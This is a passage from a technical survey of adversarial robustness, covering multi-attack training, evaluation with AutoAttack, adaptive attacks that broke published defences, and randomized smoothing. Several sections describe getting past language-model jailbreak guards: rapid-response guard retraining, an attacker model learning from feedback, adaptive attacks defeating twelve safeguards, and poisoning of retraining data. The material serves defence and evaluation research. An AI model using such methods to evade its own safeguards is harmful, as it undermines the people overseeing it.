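Accuracy under StAdv rose to 54.5% when StAdv was the newest attack, but fell back to 3.9% two updates later. The final network classified only 2.5% of images correctly under all four attacks. This rose to 36.0% when each update instead used whichever known attack had the highest loss on each image.

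*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* offers a rough account of why this happens. Suppose training on a new attack moves the parameters a distance $d$. Let $g$ be the length of the gradient of the average loss over the old and new attacks, $\psi$ the angle between that gradient and the new attack's own gradient, and $\lambda$ the largest curvature of the average loss. The average loss then changes by at most about

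$$-g\,d\cos\psi + \tfrac12 \lambda d^2,$$

which is negative only if $d < 2g\cos\psi/\lambda$. The more the attacks conflict, the smaller $\cos\psi$ is and the shorter the distance that training can safely move. Ten passes on one attack can easily go too far.

Dai and colleagues propose penalising a network for how far an attack can move its logits. They prove that the gap between the losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the distances that each can move the logits, plus a small term for sampling error. So if neither attack can move the logits far, the network cannot do well against one and very badly against the other. But penalising movement under a known attack controls only one of the two distances, and the theorem does not bound the other.

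In practice, the penalty also helped against an attack the network had not yet seen. With the penalty in the initial $L_2$ training, accuracy under StAdv was 48.2% before the network had seen any StAdv images, compared with 2.1% without it. That helps a defender who needs time to react. Dai and colleagues allow for this delay in their definition of success, which lets the loss over all known attacks rise to a looser limit during a grace period after each new attack, then requires it to return to a stricter one.

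The penalty did not reduce total training time in a comparison with training on the worst known attack for each image. Combined with a low-compute method that picks one known attack per batch, the penalty reached 34.9% against all four attacks after 26.9 hours. Training on the worst known attack, without the penalty, reached 36.0% in 26.8 hours. The last update was shorter with the penalty, taking 3.4 hours instead of 8.5. On two other datasets, retraining from scratch with all four attacks worked better than updating.

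### Choosing which attack to train on

Running every known attack on every image becomes expensive as the list grows. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* treats the choice as a gambler's problem with 21 slot machines, one per attack. At each step its method, CAS, picks a single attack at random, with higher odds for attacks that have a higher score:

$$\exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}.$$

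$R_v$ estimates how much recent training on attack $v$ has lowered the loss, both for $v$ itself and for the other attacks. $N$ is the number of picks so far, $N_v$ is the number that went to $v$, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the estimate. The second term favours attacks that have been picked less often. After 2,100 picks, if two attacks have no recent benefit, one picked 100 times scores 1.39 and one picked 10 times scores 2.24, so the second is about 1.6 times as likely to be picked next.

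CAS took about 2,400 seconds, while two methods that run all 21 attacks at every step took over 47,000. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy under attack was 51.8%, compared with 51.5% and 52.1% for those two. Picking attacks at random with fixed odds also took about 2,400 seconds and reached 51.4%, which is within about one standard deviation between runs of CAS's result. Most of the time saved therefore comes from running one attack per step, and CAS's way of choosing the attack adds little accuracy on this dataset. It added more on photographs of house numbers, where CAS scored 57.8% and random picking scored 55.9%.

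The paper also proves that CAS converges to the best parameters, with a squared error that shrinks in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The proof assumes that the list of attacks is fixed and that the loss is bowl-shaped, which isn't true of neural networks' losses. It also assumes that the same parameters are best for every mix of attacks used during training, which rules out most of the conflict between attacks.

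### One security patch per attack

*Elytra* (Neddo, Atindama and colleagues, 2025) froze networks that recognise traffic signs and trained a small adapter for each attack, much as software companies fix a new vulnerability with a small patch instead of rewriting the program. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix $W$, so the layer uses $W + AB$. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 numbers to train instead of a million.

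Each adapter worked well on its own attack. On one network, the PGD adapter raised accuracy under PGD from 75.1% to 98.4%, while an adapter trained on square stickers raised it only to 75.8%. Averaging all five adapters reduced accuracy on clean signs from 97.7% to 59.3%. When Neddo and colleagues instead trained the adapters in sequence, each on top of the ones before, accuracy was at least 98.2% under every attack, and reversing the order made almost no difference.

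Neddo and colleagues used a much easier test than Dai and colleagues, which may explain why they didn't find the same forgetting. They trained each adapter on attack images computed against the network before that adapter was added, and they kept those images fixed as the adapter changed. Danskin's theorem, which they cite in support, gives no assurance here because it applies to the worst images for the parameters being trained. The attacks were also weak, because the network with no adapter still had 73.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, which normally reduces an undefended network's accuracy to almost zero. The experiment shows that small adapters can learn several fixed attacks without interfering with one another, but an attacker would go on to attack the patched network.

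*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (2025) also reports that protection against past attacks fades as training continues. Its method adds new routes through the network at each stage and uses a separate network to predict which stage an image belongs to. An attacker could try to fool that separate network as well.

### Responding after a single example

If no classifier can resist every attack in advance, a defender could focus on reacting quickly to new ones. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful material it would otherwise refuse. A second model, the guard, reads each prompt first and blocks it if it looks like a jailbreak.

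The defence starts with one successful example from each of up to six jailbreak strategies. A language model then writes about a thousand imitations per strategy, keeping the style but changing the harmful request, and the guard trains on these together with harmless prompts. This cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds by a factor of more than 240. It cut the success rate of altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the guard had seen other ciphers, by a factor of more than 15. Much of the reduction came from the imitations. Averaged over both kinds of test, attacks succeeded 12% of the time without them and about 1.3% with them.

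Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, much like those in a simple spam filter. With one example per strategy, the rules again cut the success of attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but they did considerably worse than the retrained guard on altered versions. Spammers exploited the same weakness by moving their text into pictures.

The altered jailbreaks were written beforehand, and nobody adjusted them to beat the updated guard. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system responds may find ways to exploit it. The experiment therefore measures how well the defence learns to block the last attack and close variants of it.

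### Who pays, and how much damage comes first

In the Go arms race, nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day), or about 31 per round. Nine rounds of attack took 5,114 GPU-days, or about 568 per round. A defender who searches for attacks before release needs compute for both, and Tseng and colleagues name the compute needed for attacks as the main limit on how many rounds they could run. Leaving the search to real attackers saves the defender that compute, but exposes the system to their attacks.

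The comparison also changes if it includes all the computing the defender has used. The fresh attacker that won 81% of its games took 1,401 GPU-days, less than 5% of the computing behind the program it beat. Once someone has found an attack, others can also use it without repeating that computing, and a human expert repeated several of these attacks by hand.

Attackers may also gain from quick feedback. In *CLaaS* (2026), an attacking language model tries to make another model break its operator's instructions, and learns after each attempt whether it succeeded. A defending model that received no updates withstood one attempt in 54.3% of cases, three attempts in 27.2% and five in 16.1%. Repetition alone could explain this decline, since a model with a 54.3% chance of withstanding each independent attempt would withstand three in 16.0% of cases and five in 4.7%. Either way, a defender who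 tests against only one attempt will greatly overestimate how well the model resists a persistent attacker.

The damage before a fix depends on how long the whole response takes. Suppose attackers make $n$ attempts a day, a fraction $p$ of them succeed, the defender takes $t_1$ days to notice and $t_2$ days to update, and each success does harm $h$. The total is

$$n\,p\,(t_1 + t_2)\,h.$$

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and half succeed, a defender who takes two and a half days to notice and half a day to update the classifier will let through 1,500 attacks before the fix. Halving the update time prevents only 125 of them. Faster retraining does little for a defender who is slow to notice attacks, and Peng and colleagues assume that someone can identify a successful jailbreak afterwards.

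If 1,500 unwanted messages get past a spam filter, they are a nuisance, and the filter can still be well worth running even though spammers keep finding ways around it. Peng and colleagues similarly argue that rapid response suits cases where each failure does little harm or where an attacker needs long access to do serious damage, but that it may be inadequate where a single harmful answer is enough to cause such damage.

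### Updates that create openings

Retraining can help an attacker. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) finds that an update can improve overall robustness and still make the classifier fall for adversarial examples it used to resist. A rise in robust accuracy from 50% to 55%, for instance, may combine a gain on 10% of the images with a loss on another 5%. An attacker who has saved failed attempts can try them again after each update. The paper proposes a training method that reduces the number of such losses.

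Attackers can also use old versions of a classifier. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) studied networks that learn new classes in stages. Adversarial examples built on earlier stages often fooled later ones, partly because successive versions stay similar, and existing adversarial training methods did not protect against these attacks well enough. Someone with a copy of last year's model can therefore prepare an attack on this year's without querying it.

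A defender who trains on attacks collected from real use lets attackers supply part of the training set. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) describes six ways of tampering with one round's data so that the network learns badly in later rounds, and tests them in 4,480 simulations on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. Rapid response could be especially vulnerable to such tampering because it turns one captured example into a thousand training examples.

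## Testing a defence against an attacker who adapts

Most of the defences described so far did well in their designers' own tests. Such tests can refute a claim of robustness but can't confirm it, because accuracy under the attacks tested is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method stays fast as networks grow.

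A certificate gives a lower bound on a classifier's accuracy under attack, and testing it with actual attacks gives an upper bound. Occasionally the two nearly meet. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, attacked a digit classifier whose designers had proved that it keeps at least 93.32% accuracy. The attacks left 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. For most networks the provable bound is far lower or doesn't exist, so the estimate of robustness depends on how good the attacks are.

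### Scoring each image by its worst attack

A tester who runs several attacks has to combine the results. Suppose two attacks each fool one image in five:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | right | right | right | wrong | right | 80% |
| Attack B | right | right | right | right | wrong | 80% |
| Worse of the two | right | right | right | wrong | wrong | 60% |

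The average over attacks is 80%, and so is the lowest score under any one attack. But an attacker can run both attacks on every image and keep whichever result works, which leaves 60%. Per-input worst-case scoring measures this by counting an image as correct only if the classifier gets it right under every attack, as union accuracy does for several kinds of change. For attacks $a_1, \dots, a_k$ that make only allowed changes,

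$$\mathrm{Acc}_S \;\le\; \Pr\left[\,C(a_i(x,y)) = y \text{ for every } i\,\right] \;\le\; \min_i \mathrm{Acc}_{a_i} \;\le\; \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \mathrm{Acc}_{a_i}.$$

The per-input score is the closest of the three to worst-case accuracy. Adding another attack can lower it or leave it unchanged, but adding a weak attack raises the average.

### The 2017 competition

A competition at NIPS 2017, a machine-learning conference, showed how far apart these scores can be. The organisers, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), argued in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that testing a defence against a researcher's own attacks is not enough, because a new attack may work in a way the researcher did not anticipate. They therefore had independent teams attack one another's defences. The final round had 107 defences, 91 attacks that sought any mistake and 65 that aimed for a chosen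 class. The organisers ran the attacks on 5,000 secret photographs, with $L_\infty$ limits between 4 and 16 brightness steps. Attackers could not query the defences and had about five seconds per image.

| Defence | Final rank | Average accuracy | Accuracy under its worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that removes perturbations | 1 | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2 | 92.4% | 25.2% |
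| Random changes, then a published hardened network | 24 | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| The published network alone | 56 | 77.3% | 1.9% |

The winning team had trained its network to remove the perturbations left by 14 kinds of attack, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Judging by the raw scores, 145 attacks counted towards the final result, so an attack that cut the winner's accuracy to 11.8% lowered its average by only about 0.6 points. A real attacker who found that attack would use it every time. The last column gives the lowest accuracy under any single attack. Accuracy would be the same or lower if the attacker could choose the most effective attack for each image.

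Tramèr and colleagues had hardened the published network with ensemble adversarial training, and it won the first development round with 95.3%. They then released it, so other teams could build attacks directly on it, and in the final round it averaged 77.3%. Publication may not explain the whole fall, because the attacks had also improved in general and the photographs were different. The entry with the best worst-case score used the same network but randomly altered each image first. It held up better than the winner even against attacks built on the published network, although its attackers did not have the complete defence.

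### AutoAttack

Competitions are too slow for testing every new defence. Croce and Hein wanted a test that anyone could run without tuning, and combined four attacks into AutoAttack:

1. The first is PGD with the cross-entropy loss and an automatic step size. Ordinary PGD keeps one step size throughout, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look robust. This version begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
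2. The second uses the same search with a different loss, and aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between two classes, and succeeds if that change is within the limit. Croce and Hein included it because it sometimes works on networks with masked gradients.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the network's scores but no gradients, with up to 5,000 queries per image.

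The second attack's loss avoids the weakness that defensive distillation exploited by accident. In its simplest form it is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{Z_y - \max_{i\neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}},$$

where $Z_{(1)}$ and $Z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 8 and 5, the loss is $-2/5 = -0.4$. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves it at −0.4. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication would make the gradient vanish.

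The table shows why testing a defence against one attack is not enough. It gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under each attack, with an $L_\infty$ perturbation limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Reported | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
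| k-Winners Take All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB failed completely on k-Winners Take All, leaving its accuracy at 79.3%, the same as without any attack. Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on that defence and on eight of nine digit classifiers. The last column counts an input as correct only if none of the four attacks succeeds on it, so it can be lower than every other figure in its row.

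Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks and measured lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the exception, AutoAttack's result was within 0.03 points of the original test, which had restarted PGD 180 times. A version adapted for randomised defences lowered all nine reported figures it was tried on, seven of them by more than 10 points. Many of the reported accuracies were therefore too high because the designers had tested with too weak an attack. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

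Croce and colleagues built the RobustBench leaderboard around AutoAttack. In July 2026, *VanillaBench* still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. The leaderboard excludes classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, those that make random choices, and those that run an optimisation loop for every input, because AutoAttack may be unreliable on them. It also flags doubtful results and has a separate column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. For the top three CIFAR-10 networks in an early version, further attacks lowered the accuracy measured with AutoAttack by at most 0.06 percentage points. This suggests that AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained networks, which it has been used to test most often, but it is little evidence of how well AutoAttack would work on a new type of defence.

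### Thirteen defences with adaptive tests

An adaptive attack is designed to beat a particular defence. Hardly any defence papers included one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) checked whether this had solved the problem. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented them all with existing techniques. They reported every defence they had selected, so they did not pick easy targets afterwards. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

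The table shows six of them on CIFAR-10. The $L_\infty$ limit was about 8/255, except for the diverse ensemble, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original test | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Ensemble of deliberately diverse networks | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | about 50% | 32% |
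| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% |

Some of the original attacks stopped too early. The designers of the diverse ensemble ran PGD for only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Making three attempts per image lowered it further, to 7%. A different attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original, lowered accuracy to 5% and, after a few repeats, to zero. The designers had used several attacks, but three of them were closely related to PGD, so they tended to fail together.

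Two defences that use randomness did poorly against adapted attacks. Mixup inference blends each input with other images and averages the network's answers. Its designers had tested it by averaging several finished adversarial examples, each made by an attack that ignored the blending. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every step of the attack, which reduced accuracy to 43.9%. The same network had 42.5% accuracy without the defence, so the blending added almost no protection. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image. An attack that averaged 40 gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 32%, although adversarial training alone gave the same network design more than 40%. Its designers had trained it on an attack that was too weak, as others had with thermometer encoding.

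A subtler mistake is to give the attack an objective that can improve without bringing the attack closer to success. Asymmetrical adversarial training uses one detector per class and picks the class whose detector gives the highest score. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong classes. Suppose the correct detector scores 4 and the best wrong one scores 1. A change that adds 5 to both raises the attack's objective from 1 to 6, but the classifier still picks the correct class because its score is now 9. The new attack targeted one wrong class at a time and raised that class's score relative to the others.

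Designers also misread odd results. An attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, on which no ten-class classifier can do better than about 10%. The defence using error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy at that limit, so the attack must have been failing. The designers of the codes wrote that accuracy dropped rapidly to near zero as the limit grew, and took this as evidence against gradient masking.

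### Designing an attack from the defence

One of the thirteen, *The Odds are Odd*, shows how an attacker can work out what to do from a description of the defence. It is a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits change too much. Let $y$ be the class the network predicts and $m_i(x) = Z_y(x) - Z_i(x)$ its lead over class $i$. With random noise $\eta$, the detector rejects $x$ if

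$$m_i(x) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\left[m_i(x+\eta)\right]$$

is above a threshold for any $i$. PGD pushes for the highest loss and so produces images with an abnormally large lead, which noise cuts down. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change and stops close to the boundary, where noise easily reverses the answer. Both kinds of image fail the check, and the designers reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

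These are habits of two attacks, and an adversarial image need not have either. An attacker needs an image whose lead is of ordinary size and survives noise about as well as an ordinary image's does. Tramèr and colleagues took an unaltered picture $x_t$ of another class and searched for an allowed change that made the logits match:

$$\min_{x'} \; \left\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\right\|_2^2.$$

The resulting images always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of them. When the attack also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none, even though it rejects some ordinary images by mistake. The detector's designers had also tested an attack that averaged over noise, but it used the objective that produces an abnormal lead.

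Tramèr and colleagues objected to the evidence for the thirteen defences. Testing against an attack labelled "adaptive" is not enough if its designer adapted it to some earlier defence, or stopped at the first version that failed. They did not conclude that the ideas behind the defences were worthless. ME-Net's network, for instance, kept about 10% accuracy even without its random deletion, which is unusual for a network with no adversarial training.

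The problem has since recurred in language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes adaptive attacks that broke twelve recent safeguards. The designers of most of these safeguards had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

### When the test becomes the known attack

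Tramèr and colleagues proposed, as an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it without being robust. This applies to AutoAttack too, because it is a fixed public program. AutoAttack left the k-Winners Take All defence with 18.5% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' own attack left it with 0.16%. AutoAttack also overstated the accuracy of the Ensemble everything everywhere defence by about 50 percentage points.

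A designer can exploit these failures without meaning to. Suppose someone tries 20 versions of a defence, each with a true worst-case accuracy of 40%, and AutoAttack overestimates accuracy by 5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points between versions. The best-scoring version will score about 48.7% on average, though its true worst-case accuracy is still 40%. If the designer then modifies that version and keeps whatever raises the score, the process begins to resemble training on FGSM, with the designer in place of the optimiser. RobustBench invites outside researchers to attack its entries partly to counter this.

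*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tries to make test suites less dependent on one fixed recipe. It starts with a large pool of attacks that each look for the smallest change to an image that fools the classifier. For each image, it keeps the smallest change that any attack found, which gives per-input worst-case accuracy at every limit on the size of the change. If the smallest change for an image has size 0.4, the image counts as robust at a limit of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Running the whole pool takes a lot of computation, so the paper also builds smaller suites by repeatedly adding queries where they bring the largest improvement per query.

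The suites were tested on 13 defences that had not been used to choose their attacks. For $L_2$ changes, a suite with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack on 12 of them, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566 queries. For $L_\infty$ changes, the suites matched or beat AutoAttack on at most 10. Changing the limit also reordered the defences considerably, and 17 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places under $L_2$. But a suite is still judged against the best result from the pool of attacks, and a new defence may be vulnerable only to an attack outside that pool.

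Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. AI agents may eventually change that. *Auto-ART* summarises a 2025 experiment in which an agent broke 75% of defences in simplified exercises but only 13% in real research code. An agent using a stronger model broke 54% in the exercises and 21% in the real code. Models have improved a lot since, so these figures probably understate what agents can now do. An agent that reads the code and devises a new attack for each defence would be much harder to tune against than a fixed suite of attacks.

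### A test procedure

The advice of Tramèr and colleagues, and that of Carlini and colleagues, amounts to roughly this procedure:

1. State a claim that an experiment could refute, such as "at least 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under any $L_\infty$ change up to 8/255, by an attacker who has the parameters". An attack that exceeds the limit may be informative, but it does not refute the claim.
2. Run a standard suite such as AutoAttack. If accuracy falls below the claim, the test is over. If it doesn't, go on.
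3. Write down why existing attacks might fail on this defence. Remove its components one at a time to find out which of them stops the attack.
4. Design the simplest attack on the complete defence that deals with that reason. Check that a higher value of its objective always means a better attack, and average over any random choices.
5. Add steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling. Raise the limit until accuracy reaches zero, and look for the other signs of gradient masking.
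6. Try attacks of a different kind, including one without gradients and one built on a close copy of the defence that lacks its awkward component.
7. Score each image by its worst result over all attacks, and check with separate code that every saved image is within the limit.
8. Publish the code and parameters so that other people can attack the defence, and lower the reported figure whenever somebody succeeds.

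Step 4 takes the most skill, and the person who built the defence is poorly suited to it. Carlini and colleagues advise designers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as they can to break their own work, but it seems wiser to have someone else try as well.

### Are such attackers realistic?

Many designers object that no real attacker has the classifier's parameters, unlimited computing time and a research team. They are partly right, and Carlini and colleagues agree that a threat model needs reasonable limits, since an attacker who could do anything might rewrite the network's weights. A company that keeps its classifier on its own servers and limits queries can fairly test it against an attacker with a limited number of queries.

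But a limit on the attack has to come from the attacker's real constraints, and no real attacker has to stop after 10 steps of PGD. Nasr and colleagues compare this with cryptography, where security also depends on how much computation an attack needs, but attacks there need more than any existing computer can provide. They don't count a defence as secure in that sense if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day.

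Strong attacks are also useful for testing systems that face no attacker. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while a deliberate search may find it quickly. A defence that only increases the effort an attack takes can still be worth having. Its designers should report how many queries and how much computing time an informed attacker needs, because a buyer can't work out either from robust accuracy measured with a weak attack.

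## What protection carries over to attacks left out of training

PGD is also a single known attack, yet a network trained on it usually withstands other attacks within the same perturbation set. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on 7-step PGD in 2017 kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. RobustBench lists the same defence at 44.04% under AutoAttack, which came out three years later. Training on one attack can therefore protect against others, but this depends on the attack and on how the training uses it.

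### Why training on PGD works

One reason is that PGD training keeps changing the examples. Each time an image comes up, it attacks the current network from a new random starting point, so memorising the last perturbation helps the network very little against the next one. The deepfake detectors, by contrast, could learn the traces in a fixed set of attack images.

But FGSM training recomputes its examples too, and it can still collapse. The search must also come close to the true maximum. Suppose that for some image, PGD always gets within $\gamma$ of the highest loss in the perturbation set:

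$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{PGD}}, y) + \gamma.$$

Lowering the loss that PGD finds then lowers the upper bound on the loss under every other attack. If $\gamma = 0.1$ and PGD reaches a loss of 0.4, no allowed change can raise the loss above 0.5. The correct class keeps a probability of at least $e^{-0.5}$, or 61%, so no attack within the set can fool the network on that image. If PGD instead reaches 0.65, the bound is 0.75 and the probability could fall to 47%, so another attack might succeed.

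In the worked example on one-step training, $\gamma$ was 2.8 for FGSM, but PGD from random starting points often finds the high loss, and training can then reduce it.

Nobody can compute $\gamma$ for a large network, but it is probably usually small, because when Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from random points, the final losses clustered tightly. The final images, however, were about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set. The set therefore seems to contain many different adversarial examples of similar strength, and PGD finds different ones each time. The final losses were much lower on hardened networks than on ordinary ones.

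Attacks that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they succeed, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the classifier's answer on an image already close to the decision boundary. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports an outside test of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network. Running PGD for 100 steps barely changed the network's accuracy, from 57.4% to 57.2%, but adding 1,000 random restarts lowered it to 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

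The network must also be large enough. When Mądry and colleagues trained a very small network on images altered by PGD, it assigned every image to the same class, although it could learn to classify ordinary images accurately when trained on those instead.

The strength of the training attack matters for text as well. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how well language models trained as spam filters resist GCG, an attack that uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to insert. All 16 training runs that used GCG reduced its success rate to 10% or less, but no model of any size reached that level after training on randomly chosen text. This comparison does not test whether training on GCG protects against a different strong attack.

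Even good PGD training protects mainly against changes no larger than those used in training. The digit network of Mądry and colleagues, trained with changes of up to 0.3, did at least as well against smaller changes, but its accuracy fell sharply a little above 0.3.

### The best current results

The top CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench is from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. *VanillaBench* instead ranks MeanSparse first because it scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. MeanSparse is a method that modifies an already hardened network, and its score fell to 73.10% when the attack used BPDA to get around the modification.

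*VanillaBench* gives MeanSparse's 62.12% as the leaderboard's best robust accuracy on ImageNet. This figure may be slightly too high, since MeanSparse's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 44.78% to 42.25% under an adaptive attack, according to RobustBench. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a higher figure than any in *VanillaBench*.

| Images and $L_\infty$ limit | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary network, clean |
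|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% | 91.00% |

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen by almost 30 points since 2017, but an attack still costs the best network 20 points.

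Hardening also lowers accuracy on clean images. The ten most robust networks in each category of *VanillaBench* average 5.85 points below the best ordinary network on CIFAR-10, 13.06 points below on ImageNet and 21.21 points below on CIFAR-100. This is partly because the ordinary networks often have better designs. Compared with ordinary networks of the same design, hardened ones average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet, though both of these averages include older and weaker defences.

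The progress on CIFAR-10 took a great deal of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues used ten PGD steps per training image, so each training step took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They also generated 300 million synthetic images, compared with the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. In total, training took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations.

To see how far more computation could go, they trained networks of many sizes on different amounts and qualities of synthetic data. They then fitted a formula to the results. For perfect synthetic data, it is

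$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ remains. The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors.

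In a small study, people correctly classified only about 90% of the images from AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues attribute most of the human errors to images that no longer match their original labels, such as a horse that no longer looks like one. So even within a limit of 8/255, an attack can change the correct label of a 32-by-32-pixel image. That may explain about 10 points of the missing robust accuracy, leaving another 16 for better training to recover.

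Wang and colleagues reduced the computation needed for large-scale training by starting with a weak attack. They first trained their networks on shrunken images attacked with one or two PGD steps, then briefly on full-size images attacked with three. In a test with a smaller network, using one step in the first stage gave 52.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, the same as using three. Their largest network had a billion parameters and was trained on more than a billion images. Training it still took about 15 times the computation of the previous best.

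Three-step PGD remains a common choice for training. The four main ImageNet networks in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) all trained on it, and the study measured their robustness with 100-step PGD and AutoAttack.

### Certificates

All of these accuracies could fall if someone finds a better attack. Randomised smoothing avoids this problem by giving a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. It starts with any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, by adding random noise to the image many times and taking the most common answer:

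$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \Pr\left[\,f(x+\eta) = c\,\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

The noise $\eta$ changes every pixel value independently, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common answer and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. Then no change with an $L_2$ size below

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

alters the answer of $g$. The function $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The proof works as follows:

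1. Adding $\delta$ to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the probabilities cannot change much.
2. The probability of class A falls fastest if $f$ answers A on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and the attacker moves the cloud straight across it. A standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, rules out anything worse.
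3. In that worst case, the probability of A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. By the same reasoning, the probability of B rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$.
4. The two are equal when $\|\delta\|_2 = R$, so A stays ahead for any smaller change.

For example, let $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. The values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

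$$R = 0.25 \times (2.326 + 2.326) \approx 1.16.$$

If an attacker makes a change of size 1, class A still has a probability of at least 63% and class B at most 37%. If the change is of size 1.16, both probabilities could be 50%.

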